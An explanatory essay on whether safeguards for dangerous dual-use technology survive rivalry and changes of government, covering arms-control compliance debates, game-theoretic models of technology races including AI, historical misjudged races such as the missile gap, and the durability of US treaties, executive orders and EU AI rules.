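# Which strategies for managing dangerous technology survive competition and political change

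## What it means for a strategy to survive

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, or both beneficial and harmful ones. An enrichment plant can make uranium fuel for power stations or material for bombs, and a DNA synthesiser can help someone develop a vaccine or build a pathogen. Governments, companies and scientists have tried to keep the benefits and limit the harm through treaties that cap or ban weapons, restrictions on the sale of materials and equipment, pauses in research, and codes of conduct that industries write for themselves. Some of these arrangements have lasted for decades, but others collapsed within a few years or remained formally in force although the parties ignored them. Two pressures, competition and political change, recur in the failures.

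Competitive pressure is the gain an actor expects from dropping a precaution while its rivals keep it, or the loss it expects from keeping the precaution while they drop it. Five naval powers faced this pressure after they agreed in Washington in 1922 to limit their warships. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom report in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that Japan and Italy each built a cruiser a fifth larger than they had announced, and that Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics held it back from responding to those it knew about.

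Political change is a change of government, leadership, budget or public attention that alters support for a policy. For example, the United States sponsored the United Nations negotiations on the law of the sea, which ran for more than ten years, but a new US administration found the resulting convention unacceptable. Chayes and Chayes (1993) described the convention as derailed in *On Compliance*. It entered into force in 1994, but without the United States.

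### Four tests

For a strategy to succeed, somebody has to adopt it, it has to stay in force, the people and states it binds have to obey it, and it has to lower the risk that prompted it. A strategy can succeed or fail at each of these separately, and arguments about it often shift from one to another.

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, although the Soviet Union violated it for years by running a large secret weapons programme. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, open for signature since 1996, has never entered into force, yet almost all states have behaved as if it were in force.

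Governments can also comply with an agreement without reducing the risk it addresses. According to Chayes and Chayes, members of the International Whaling Convention complied fully with the quotas its commission set, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high. SALT II, the 1979 American-Soviet agreement on long-range nuclear arms, also set loose limits. According to Downs and colleagues, its terms allowed the number of weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, so a government could have kept to every clause and still added heavily to its arsenal.

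Some violations need not mean that a strategy has failed. Chayes and Chayes argue that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of overall compliance, judged by the interests it protects. The ban on chemical weapons fits that description fairly well. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, notes that states and a few individuals have acquired and even used chemical weapons despite the ban, but also that the weapons could be far more widespread. How many violations are tolerable depends on the weapon. A single hidden stock of a contagious agent could undo most of the benefit of a ban, whereas a few hidden stocks of gas shells would not.

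### Why the long run matters

A safeguard that lasts ten years is good enough for many hazards. Writers on the long-term future want safeguards to last much longer, largely because of two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

The technological completion conjecture, which Sandberg quotes from Bostrom's essay *The Future of Humanity* (2009), holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Sandberg grants that this is false taken literally, because time and resources are finite and the number of possible machines grows so fast with the number of parts that people will never build some quite simple ones. He thinks the relevant question is whether an advanced civilisation, or a small group inside it, could get any significant capability it wanted. The conjecture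 doesn't specify how long this would take. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer in the 1820s, but engineers didn't finish most of it until 1991.

If the conjecture is right, a ban can only delay a technology. Sandberg's own survey of bans includes apparent counterexamples, such as those on blinding laser weapons, military weather modification and human reproductive cloning. But these restrictions have lasted decades at most, and he attributes the success of the cloning bans to very low demand. The conjecture is also hard to test because it covers the whole future of technology and no finite period of restraint could refute it, so it is better treated as a reason for caution than as a finding.

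The other idea comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, which he considers lucky.

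Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems where vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary widely, so many actors pursue their own interest and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts longer than a decade.

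One type of vulnerability on his list involves powerful states with ordinary motives rather than a lone fanatic. These states can cause devastation, and extreme competitive pressure gives them an incentive to do so, for instance because whoever strikes first survives.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as nearly random, when researchers could map the space of possible technologies and find the dangerous branches in advance. He adds that the number of people who want destruction is not fixed, and that totalitarian rule helps to produce them, which counts against heavy surveillance as a remedy. He presents these points more as additions to Bostrom's proposals than as a refutation. A good map would narrow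 the set of technologies that need guarding, but it would not shorten the time they need it, because people would still have to refrain from developing them year after year.

Safeguards need to last because some vulnerabilities may be permanent. In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability closes when protection becomes affordable, as a vaccine might do for a particular pathogen. Even a short delay is valuable while protection is on its way. But if no protection is possible, the world stays vulnerable permanently, and a safeguard that only delays the harm will eventually fail.

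### How small yearly risks add up

If a safeguard has the same chance *p* of failing each year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 2 percent yearly chance of failure, it has about a 36 percent chance of lasting 50 years (0.98^50). Cutting the yearly chance of failure to 0.5 percent raises that to 78 percent.

| Yearly chance of failure | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 25 years | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years |
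|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 28% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 82% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 88% | 78% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

A safeguard that depends on several parties is less likely to last. Suppose an agreement collapses if any one of five states leaves, and each state independently has a 2 percent chance of leaving in a given year. The agreement then has nearly a 10 percent chance of collapsing each year and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 50 years. Redundancy improves the odds. If either of two safeguards is sufficient alone, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one lasts 50 years is about 60 percent. That figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence, and a single election or war scare could remove both safeguards.

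The constant rate is a simplification too. Some arrangements are fragile at first and become more stable later, while others weaken as the technology gets cheaper. The direction matters a great deal for a permanent vulnerability, because a safeguard with any fixed yearly chance of failure, however small, is certain to fail eventually. If the 2 percent rate halved every decade instead, the safeguard would have roughly a two-in-three chance of never failing. It is therefore worth asking whether a strategy becomes harder to undo with age.

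### What a good compliance record is worth

The natural way to estimate failure rates is to look at past cases, but there are fewer than one might expect. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) catalogues about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, the date of the earliest she could identify. That is about seven per decade, and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Her broad definition covers any written agreement by which potential enemies restrain their military capabilities or behaviour, including the creation of demilitarised zones and the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors imposed on Germany.

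She attributes the scarcity partly to problems with monitoring, the gathering of information about what another party does. If monitoring is too weak, it misses cheating, and if it is too intrusive, it shows an adversary where to strike. Either problem may leave a state worse off than it would be with no agreement. She also argues that political upheaval in a rival state can make agreement more likely. The total of 225 is a base rate for adoption only. It doesn't measure how long the agreements lasted or what they achieved, and it omits unwritten restraint.

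Those agreements are also not a random sample of the ones states could have made. Downs and colleagues based their 1996 article on this selection problem. They argued that states choose which treaties to sign and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect the parties to break. They agreed that states generally keep their treaties with little enforcement, but because of this selection, they did not think that record shows enforcement is unnecessary.

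Their illustration is a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done harm. Her district's orchestras have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, finds equally few in both, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But an orchestra short of practice will play Haydn and avoid Mahler, so she can learn very little from counting mistakes unless she allows for the difficulty of the music.

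For treaties, the counterpart of musical difficulty is what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Their simple model shows why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Two countries have tariffs of 100 percent and consider equal cuts. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more in the short run by cheating, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefit as the cuts get deeper. Threatening to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to protect a 5 percent cut, but even threatening to suspend it forever protects nothing deeper than about 37 percent. The figures depend on the payoffs they assumed, but the pattern is more general. It implies that governments unable or unwilling to punish cheating will sign shallow treaties and then keep them.

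They find much of the arms control record shallow in this sense. The first SALT agreement froze land-based missile launchers at existing numbers but let both sides add missiles on submarines. The later START treaty fits their argument less well, because it cut the delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent without provisions for punishment. They concede that such agreements exist, but add that the Soviet political system was nearing its end, so there is no good estimate of what Moscow would have built without the treaty.

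Downs and colleagues were replying to what they call the managerial school, which treats non-compliance as a problem to manage rather than an offence to punish. Its best-known members, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, had already given much of an answer in their 1993 article. They take a general propensity to comply as a working assumption, useful to anyone who wants to improve compliance. They do not rely on a compliance rate because, they say, nobody can verify one. They ask, for example, how to weigh Iraq's steady respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

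They also see nothing suspicious in treaties that fit the interests of the states that sign them. International law binds states only by consent, and years of negotiation can change what a government takes its interests to be. A loose first agreement may lead states to take a problem more seriously. Signing a treaty also means that later misconduct draws a stronger reaction. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence with no treaty against it, the United States would have made some matching military or political move. Building the same defence in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have provoked hostility across the whole relationship. These writers think states rarely violate treaties deliberately, and more often fall short because the wording is vague, they lack the capacity to comply, or the change takes longer than the treaty allowed.

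Both camps cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, with little success. A 1978 agreement instead required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance was close to perfect, although the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. Managerial writers stress the better design and the greater transparency. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Their explanation fits this case better, since transparency worked there alongside a serious penalty. But they also concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute resolution combined.

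An unbroken record is weaker evidence than it looks, even before accounting for selection effects. A safeguard with an almost 6 percent chance of failing each year still has a one in twenty chance of lasting 50 years without a failure. If the parties also had little to gain from defection (breaking or leaving an arrangement to gain an advantage over those who keep to it), those years hardly tested the safeguard.

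The record counts for more when the parties would have gained by defecting but held back, or when a government hostile to the arrangement came to power and kept it. Judging this requires an estimate of what they would have done without the arrangement. Downs and colleagues suggest using the state of affairs at signing or the trend in the years before it, both admittedly crude. They also expect selection to distort the sample of violations less than the sample of treaties, because violations should cluster where cheating is advantageous. The oversized cruisers of the 1920s and 1930s are therefore better evidence about competitive pressure than the long life of the Moscow–Washington hotline, which neither government had much reason to cut.

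## How competition wears down precautions

Rivals sometimes drop a precaution that all of them would have liked to keep. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why they do this and when the pressure to do it is strongest.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. They had artificial intelligence in mind, but they note that the model fits other races where finishing first brings a large advantage. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster, so if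 the winner chose 0.4, there is a 60 percent chance of disaster.

A team receives 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader chooses safety *s*. If the laggard accepts defeat, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader succeeds multiplied by what that success is worth to the laggard. To win instead, the laggard has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is also roughly the payoff it can then expect. Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), or in other words if *s*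 is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader can only prevent this by lowering its own safety to that point:

winner's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ/*e*

With a lead of 0.2, the winner's safety is 40 percent at an enmity of 0.5 and 20 percent at an enmity of 1. Two evenly matched teams take no precautions. The team that is behind never overtakes in this model, but the possibility is enough to make the leader less careful.

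Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The table uses their formulas to show the chance of disaster when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
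|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than corner-cutting. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Surprisingly, the race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone could do much to control what teams know. They see more promise in reducing enmity through joint projects and in encouraging teams to merge.

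### Waiting, luck and the desperate laggard

These results depend on a race that happens once, with fixed capabilities and a certain winner. The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which the racers can wait. There are three levels of knowledge about a technology, and in every period each of two states has some chance of advancing to the next level. In any period a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or hold off. A state that reaches the third level can deploy safely. Both states consider a disaster worse than losing.

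According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard holds back if the rivalry is only moderate or its own technology is too crude to have much chance of working. If enmity is high and the crude version has a reasonable chance of working, the laggard cuts corners and gambles. In that case, catching up lowers the shared risk, because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

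The same model implies that safety research can backfire. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Above about 20 percent, they wait or settle for a weaker version. Research that reduced the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent would make the whole race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Large safety improvements still help. Even small ones may help in a very hostile race, because the states are already deploying their riskiest versions.

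Armstrong and colleagues find that a race is most dangerous when competitors are tied, whereas Stafford and colleagues find that a tie can be safer than a gap. In the first model, somebody builds the technology immediately and whoever is ahead always wins, so tied competitors have no lead to give up for safety. In the second, a state can win with inferior technology, which tempts a desperate laggard to take the risk. Evenly matched states can also wait, because each still has a good chance of winning later.

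*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the single race but adds luck. A state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 73 percent if it is 5 and 98 percent if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, and the model reduces to the earlier formula of lead divided by enmity.

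Whether states are safer knowing each other's capabilities depends on how much luck affects the race. States that learn they are far apart take more precautions, while those that learn they are close together take fewer. In a highly decisive race, where luck matters little, the second effect is larger, so it is safer for each state to know only its own capability, as Armstrong and colleagues found for bitter rivals. In a less decisive race, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities too. In one worked example with high enmity, the switch happens at a decisiveness (*m*) of about 6. However, it is still at least as safe for states to know no one's capability as to know only their own.

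It is hard to tell how decisive a real race is, so Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from how confident the scientists were. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American programme had become secret and urgent. But the United States had also entered the war by then, so it is unclear how much of the change came from greater certainty and how much from greater enmity.

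Greater enmity never makes the race safer in any of the three models. The rivals in all three models also can't make an agreement and punish each other for breaking it, which is a serious limitation.

### Why quick detection matters

Governments usually deal with each other repeatedly, and the repeated prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of that situation. Suppose two rivals have agreed to keep a precaution. In each period, each receives 3 if both keep it and 1 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that one receives 5 and the other receives 0. If they met only once, each would do better by dropping the precaution whatever the other did, so both would end up with 1.

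When parties interact repeatedly, restraint is possible because each can threaten to drop the precaution permanently if it sees the other cheat. Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor δ, the weight a party gives to the next period's payoff compared with this one's. A government that expects to lose office or the agreement to lapse has a lower δ.

If cheating takes *k* periods to discover, the cheater receives 5 in each of those periods and 1 in every period afterwards, instead of a steady 3. Adding up the discounted payoffs, restraint is worthwhile if:

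3 ≥ 5(1 − δ^*k*) + δ^*k*, which simplifies to δ^*k* ≥ ½

Deterring cheating requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 if the other party detects it after one period, 0.79 after three and 0.87 after five. Suppose a period is one year and a government discounts the future only because the agreement might end for reasons other than cheating. With a five-year delay in detection, the government would cheat if it put the yearly chance of such an ending above 13 percent.

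In Downs and colleagues' tariff example, longer punishment could protect a deeper agreement. Faster detection has a similar effect without requiring a harsher threat, but governments often refuse the necessary inspections for fear of exposing military secrets. Reducing the payoff from cheating also helps. With a five-period delay, reducing it from 5 to 4 would lower the threshold from 0.87 to 0.80.

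Limiting the harm of being cheated also helps. The cheated party's payoff of 0 doesn't appear in the formula, but it matters once a party doubts its rival. Suppose a government has a discount factor of 0.8, cheating is detected after one period, and the rival either honours the agreement or cheats from the start. Restraint is worthwhile if the government sees at least a 14 percent chance that the rival is honest. If the payoff from being cheated were −10 instead of 0, that threshold would rise to 65 percent. A research programme that would let the government catch up quickly reduces the loss from being cheated, though a suspicious rival may take it for preparation to cheat.

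Even when the condition holds, restraint isn't guaranteed, because two parties that expect each other to cheat will both cheat. And because the threatened retaliation is permanent, a false alarm would end an agreement that nobody had broken.

### When reassurance is enough

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis contrasted the prisoner's dilemma with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag, the result each likes best. But any hunter can leave to catch a rabbit alone, and a hunter who expects the others to leave should go too.

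Swapping the two highest payoffs turns the earlier game into a stag hunt, with 5 for joint restraint and 3 for abandoning a partner who holds back. Neither party now gains by abandoning a partner it expects to hold back. Even if the parties meet only once, each should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other will. Reassurance can therefore be enough without any threat of punishment. But if the payoff for being abandoned were −10, a party would need to be about 85 percent confident that the other would hold back, so reassurance is much harder when a mistake could be fatal.

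Governments have difficulty knowing whether a rival wants to win or only wants safety, because a rival that wants to win has good reason to claim otherwise. Military technology makes this worse because, as Jervis argued, states that can't tell defensive measures from offensive ones tend to assume the worst and arm in response.

Sarah Kreps applies this argument to artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, roughly human-level abilities) in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection. She thinks a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do is more dangerous than the technology's arrival, so fast, visible progress could make crises less likely. But she concedes that openness creates its own prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress to a secretive rival may end up worse off.

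Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is a danger. He notes that AI companies sometimes used to hold finished models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testing before release typically took days or weeks. He attributes some of the change to more mature safety procedures and some to competition. If he is right, Kreps's proposal would remove some uncertainty but also take away time needed for testing. The game-theoretic results also suggest that openness would help more in an uncertain race than in a close race to an obvious finish.

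### The German bomb

The models assume that racers know the rules and roughly how far ahead or behind they are. But in two of the most important races of the twentieth century, the United States badly misjudged its rival.

Many of the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb did so because they feared that Germany would build one first. Germany decided against an all-out effort in June 1942. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists working on the bomb thought it would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the materials and workers were needed elsewhere (Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022).

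The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the project brought nuclear weapons into the world earlier and gave the Soviet Union secrets to steal. Albert Einstein, whose support helped start the American effort, told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

Belfield and Ruhl accept that American scientists were right to push for the bomb in 1942, when they had so little intelligence about the German programme. Their case is stronger against the failure to find out more and reconsider. Ellsberg, whom Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, says the project continued to take unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. The project's best-known safety question was Edward Teller's fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this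 to be very unlikely, but some physicists remained worried until the first test in July 1945. By then Germany had surrendered two months earlier, so the United States was no longer racing it for the bomb, though the continuing war with Japan was still a reason to hurry.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced a successful intercontinental ballistic missile test in August 1957 and launched two satellites over the following weeks. A CIA study (1975) traces the "missile gap" controversy to an intelligence estimate written in response, in which analysts judged that the Soviet test programme had an extremely high priority and might be a crash effort. Premier Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this impression by saying that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

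The American services disagreed widely about how many Soviet missiles to expect. A top-secret memorandum from May 1961, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, lists the forecasts they had made a year earlier.

| Soviet intercontinental missiles on launchers | Mid-1961 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA forecast, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy forecast, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
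| US intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | – |
| US intelligence estimate, 1963 | 4 | 105–120 |

The forecasts in the last column are for mid-1963, and the final estimate is for October. The larger numbers mattered because that many missiles could threaten American bomber bases. A 1960 *National Intelligence Estimate*, since published by the State Department, warned that the Soviet Union could do so by the start of 1961 under either of the two larger programmes it considered.

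In late 1961, better intelligence, including photographs, showed that the supposed Soviet lead in missiles did not exist. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), issued that September, lowered the estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, although the head of Air Force intelligence still thought about 50 likely. Belfield and Ruhl, following Ellsberg, say the 1961 estimate gave a figure of exactly four, against about 40 American missiles, but in the State Department's published records the figure of four launchers at one site appears in an estimate from 1963. The United States had been ahead whether the Soviet Union had four launchers or 10 to 25.

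American assumptions were partly to blame for the error, so more data would not have fully corrected it. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and came closer to the truth about these missiles. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) maintains that the estimates contributed to the crisis but didn't cause it, and points instead to the shock of the Soviet achievements and to public comparisons between estimated Soviet forces and planned American ones. The agency was defending its own record, but the wide disagreement in the table suggests that officials could choose the number that suited them.

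Emery-Xu and colleagues see the episode as support for their model, because a state that believed it was behind took more risks than it would have with accurate information. They suggest credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But Khrushchev was bluffing to make a weak force look strong, so he had little reason to disclose.

The later build-up fits their explanation less well. The United States had about 40 intercontinental missiles in 1961 and more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the growth came after Washington learned that it was ahead. Some of those missiles were presumably already on order, but by their explanation a country that discovers it is far ahead should ease off. The false belief helps to explain why the programme became urgent in the late 1950s, but it can't explain the programme's eventual size.

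### When the race is real

Belfield and Ruhl conclude that governments should be sceptical of claims about new arms races and invest heavily in intelligence before reacting to them. They consider AI especially prone to false alarms, and cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can easily fake progress in AI and that its rivals may then spend heavily trying to match something that doesn't exist. They add that not every sprint for a new weapon is a mistake.

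Other analysts worry more about complacency. Kroenig (2022), in *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity*, notes that Russia has modernised its strategic nuclear forces since the mid-2000s and built other nuclear weapons, many of them outside the New START treaty, while China has been adding warheads. These forces are real, unlike the hundreds of Soviet missiles forecast for 1961. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, relies on 1970s work by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who rejected the view that the United States had driven the arms race with the Soviet Union, and cites Colin Gray's argument that countries arm for many reasons of their own. An article in War on the Rocks makes a related criticism, describing Cold War studies that grew out of concern that the idea of action and reaction had misled American policy.

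If a rival is arming for its own reasons, neither threats nor reassurance will change its behaviour much, and a state that holds back alone will fall behind. Brundage wants more caution but expects states to find the disadvantage of being more careful than their rivals intolerable.

This objection is strongest when the rivals are close and a small lead is decisive. It was much weaker in 1961, when the United States had about ten times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union. Slowing down for a few months would have done the United States little harm, even if the Soviet Union had ignored it.

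## What happens to safety policy when governments change

An election or a budget squeeze may be enough to make a government drop a precaution, even without pressure from a rival. How quickly the policy disappears depends partly on its legal form. In the United States, the effort needed to adopt a policy does not reliably predict the effort needed to undo it.

| Instrument | What it takes to adopt | What it takes to undo |
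|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president's signature | The next president's signature |
| Agency rule | Public notice, comments and a reasoned explanation | The same procedure again, with reasons that satisfy a court |
| Executive agreement with another state | The president, usually under powers Congress has already granted | Usually the president alone |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two-thirds of each house over a veto | Another statute |
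| Ratified treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting, then the president | In practice, the president giving notice under the treaty's terms |

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies training the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department announced within days of the order, continued to operate, although the new administration changed its name and mission.

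Agency rules are harder to reverse. In 1977 the Transportation Department required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, and in 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled the requirement. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that the department had not adequately explained the cancellation, and the department issued a new version in 1984. Recent rules are less protected because Congress can cancel them by simple majorities if the president agrees.

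### The Iran deal and the treaties that presidents left

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, China and Russia to limit its nuclear programme and accept close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. President Obama never sent the deal to the Senate as a treaty. The Trump administration withdrew from it in 2018 (Budlong, 2021, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*). International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits, so American participation ended because of political change, not Iranian cheating. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

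A treaty might have been harder to abandon than the Iran nuclear deal, but Obama had no realistic chance of getting one, so without this fragile deal there would probably have been no agreement. In September 2015, 58 of the 100 senators voted to advance a resolution against the deal, two short of the 60 they needed.

Ratification doesn't stop a president from leaving a treaty, and the Senate voted on none of the three American exits from ratified treaties recorded in *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control* (Masters and Baumgartner). George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in June 2002, saying it prevented the United States from building defences against terrorists and states such as Iran and North Korea. Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of about 300 to 3,400 miles, in August 2019. In November 2020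 he left the Treaty on Open Skies, which let members fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory.

The US withdrawal from the INF Treaty followed political change, but also years of US accusations that Russia was cheating by testing and deploying a banned cruise missile. NATO allies supported that withdrawal, but many of them regretted the US withdrawal from Open Skies. Still, the ABM and INF treaties each lasted about thirty years, through several changes of president.

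Congress has tried to close this gap for one treaty. A law passed in December 2023 forbids the president to withdraw the United States from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no court has ruled on it.

### Do treaties last longer than executive agreements?

Under international law, an executive agreement binds the United States as firmly as a treaty, and some legal scholars have argued that the country could do without treaties. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* tested this by measuring how long each kind of agreement lasts. It covered 7,966 agreements from 1982 to 2012 that appeared in the State Department's annual list of agreements in force, about 5 percent of them treaties. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended once it dropped off the list. A fifth had ended, after an average of 7.3 years.

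He used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how a characteristic raises or lowers the risk that an agreement still in force will end at any given moment. He controlled for the president who signed, the subject and the partner country, and in some versions also for divided government and the president's strength in the Senate. Treaties outlasted executive agreements in every version, even when he dropped the shortest-lived tenth of agreements in case presidents had made those without Congress.

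Nyarko estimates that a typical treaty made in 1982 had a 14 percent chance of breaking down by 2012, against 40 percent for a typical executive agreement. His conclusion instead gives 15 and 50 percent, but these appear to be cumulative hazards, which add up yearly failure rates and overstate the probability. Converting them (1 − e^−0.15 and 1 − e^−0.5) gives 14 and 39 percent, close to his other figures. If they are cumulative hazards, a treaty fails at about 0.5 percent a year and an executive agreement at about 1.7 percent.

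Rewriting an executive agreement as a treaty would not necessarily make it last longer. Presidents choose the form, and they may save treaties for promises they already intend to keep. Nyarko thinks treaties work mainly as a signal, because a president who makes the effort to win over two-thirds of the Senate shows other governments that the commitment is serious. If so, the gap in durability between treaties and executive agreements should be widest when the president has little Senate support. It was only slightly wider, with a treaty's failure rate 73 percent below that of an executive agreement when support was low and 69 percent below when it was high. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary, since no president in the period could ratify a treaty without votes from the other party.

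His measure also counts planned endings the same way as broken promises. For example, the START I arms treaty counts as a death although it expired on schedule in 2009. If presidents use executive agreements for short projects, those agreements would end sooner than treaties even if nobody broke a promise. Only 1 percent of the defence agreements in the study were treaties, so it provides little evidence about arms control in particular.

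### What slows a reversal

A veto point is a person or body that must consent before a policy can change. Repealing a federal statute normally takes a majority in the House, 60 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. These veto points protect a safety law once it exists, but they also make the law harder to pass and harder to update when the technology changes.

Legal hurdles only partly explain why some reforms last. *Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, traces what happened to American reforms after Congress passed them. In 1978 Congress deregulated air fares and routes, and it later closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency airlines would have asked for protection. Meanwhile, airlines rebuilt their networks around hubs, so returning to the old system would have been very expensive. The tax reform of 1986 lowered rates and removed many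 tax breaks, but the committees that granted tax breaks kept their powers, and few businesses had invested in a simpler code. Later Congresses restored many of the breaks.

Patashnik concludes that a reform is more likely to last if it dismantles the institutions its opponents would use and if people make investments that would lose value without it. His cases are mostly economic, and the second condition may be harder for safety rules to meet. Safety rules benefit the public by preventing accidents, but people rarely organise to support them for that, while companies see the cost of compliance every year. However, a company that has already paid to comply has a reason to defend the rule against competitors that haven't.

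### The European deadline that moved

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and policing, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect six days before that deadline postponed it to 2 December 2027. Systems built into products such as medical devices have until August 2028.

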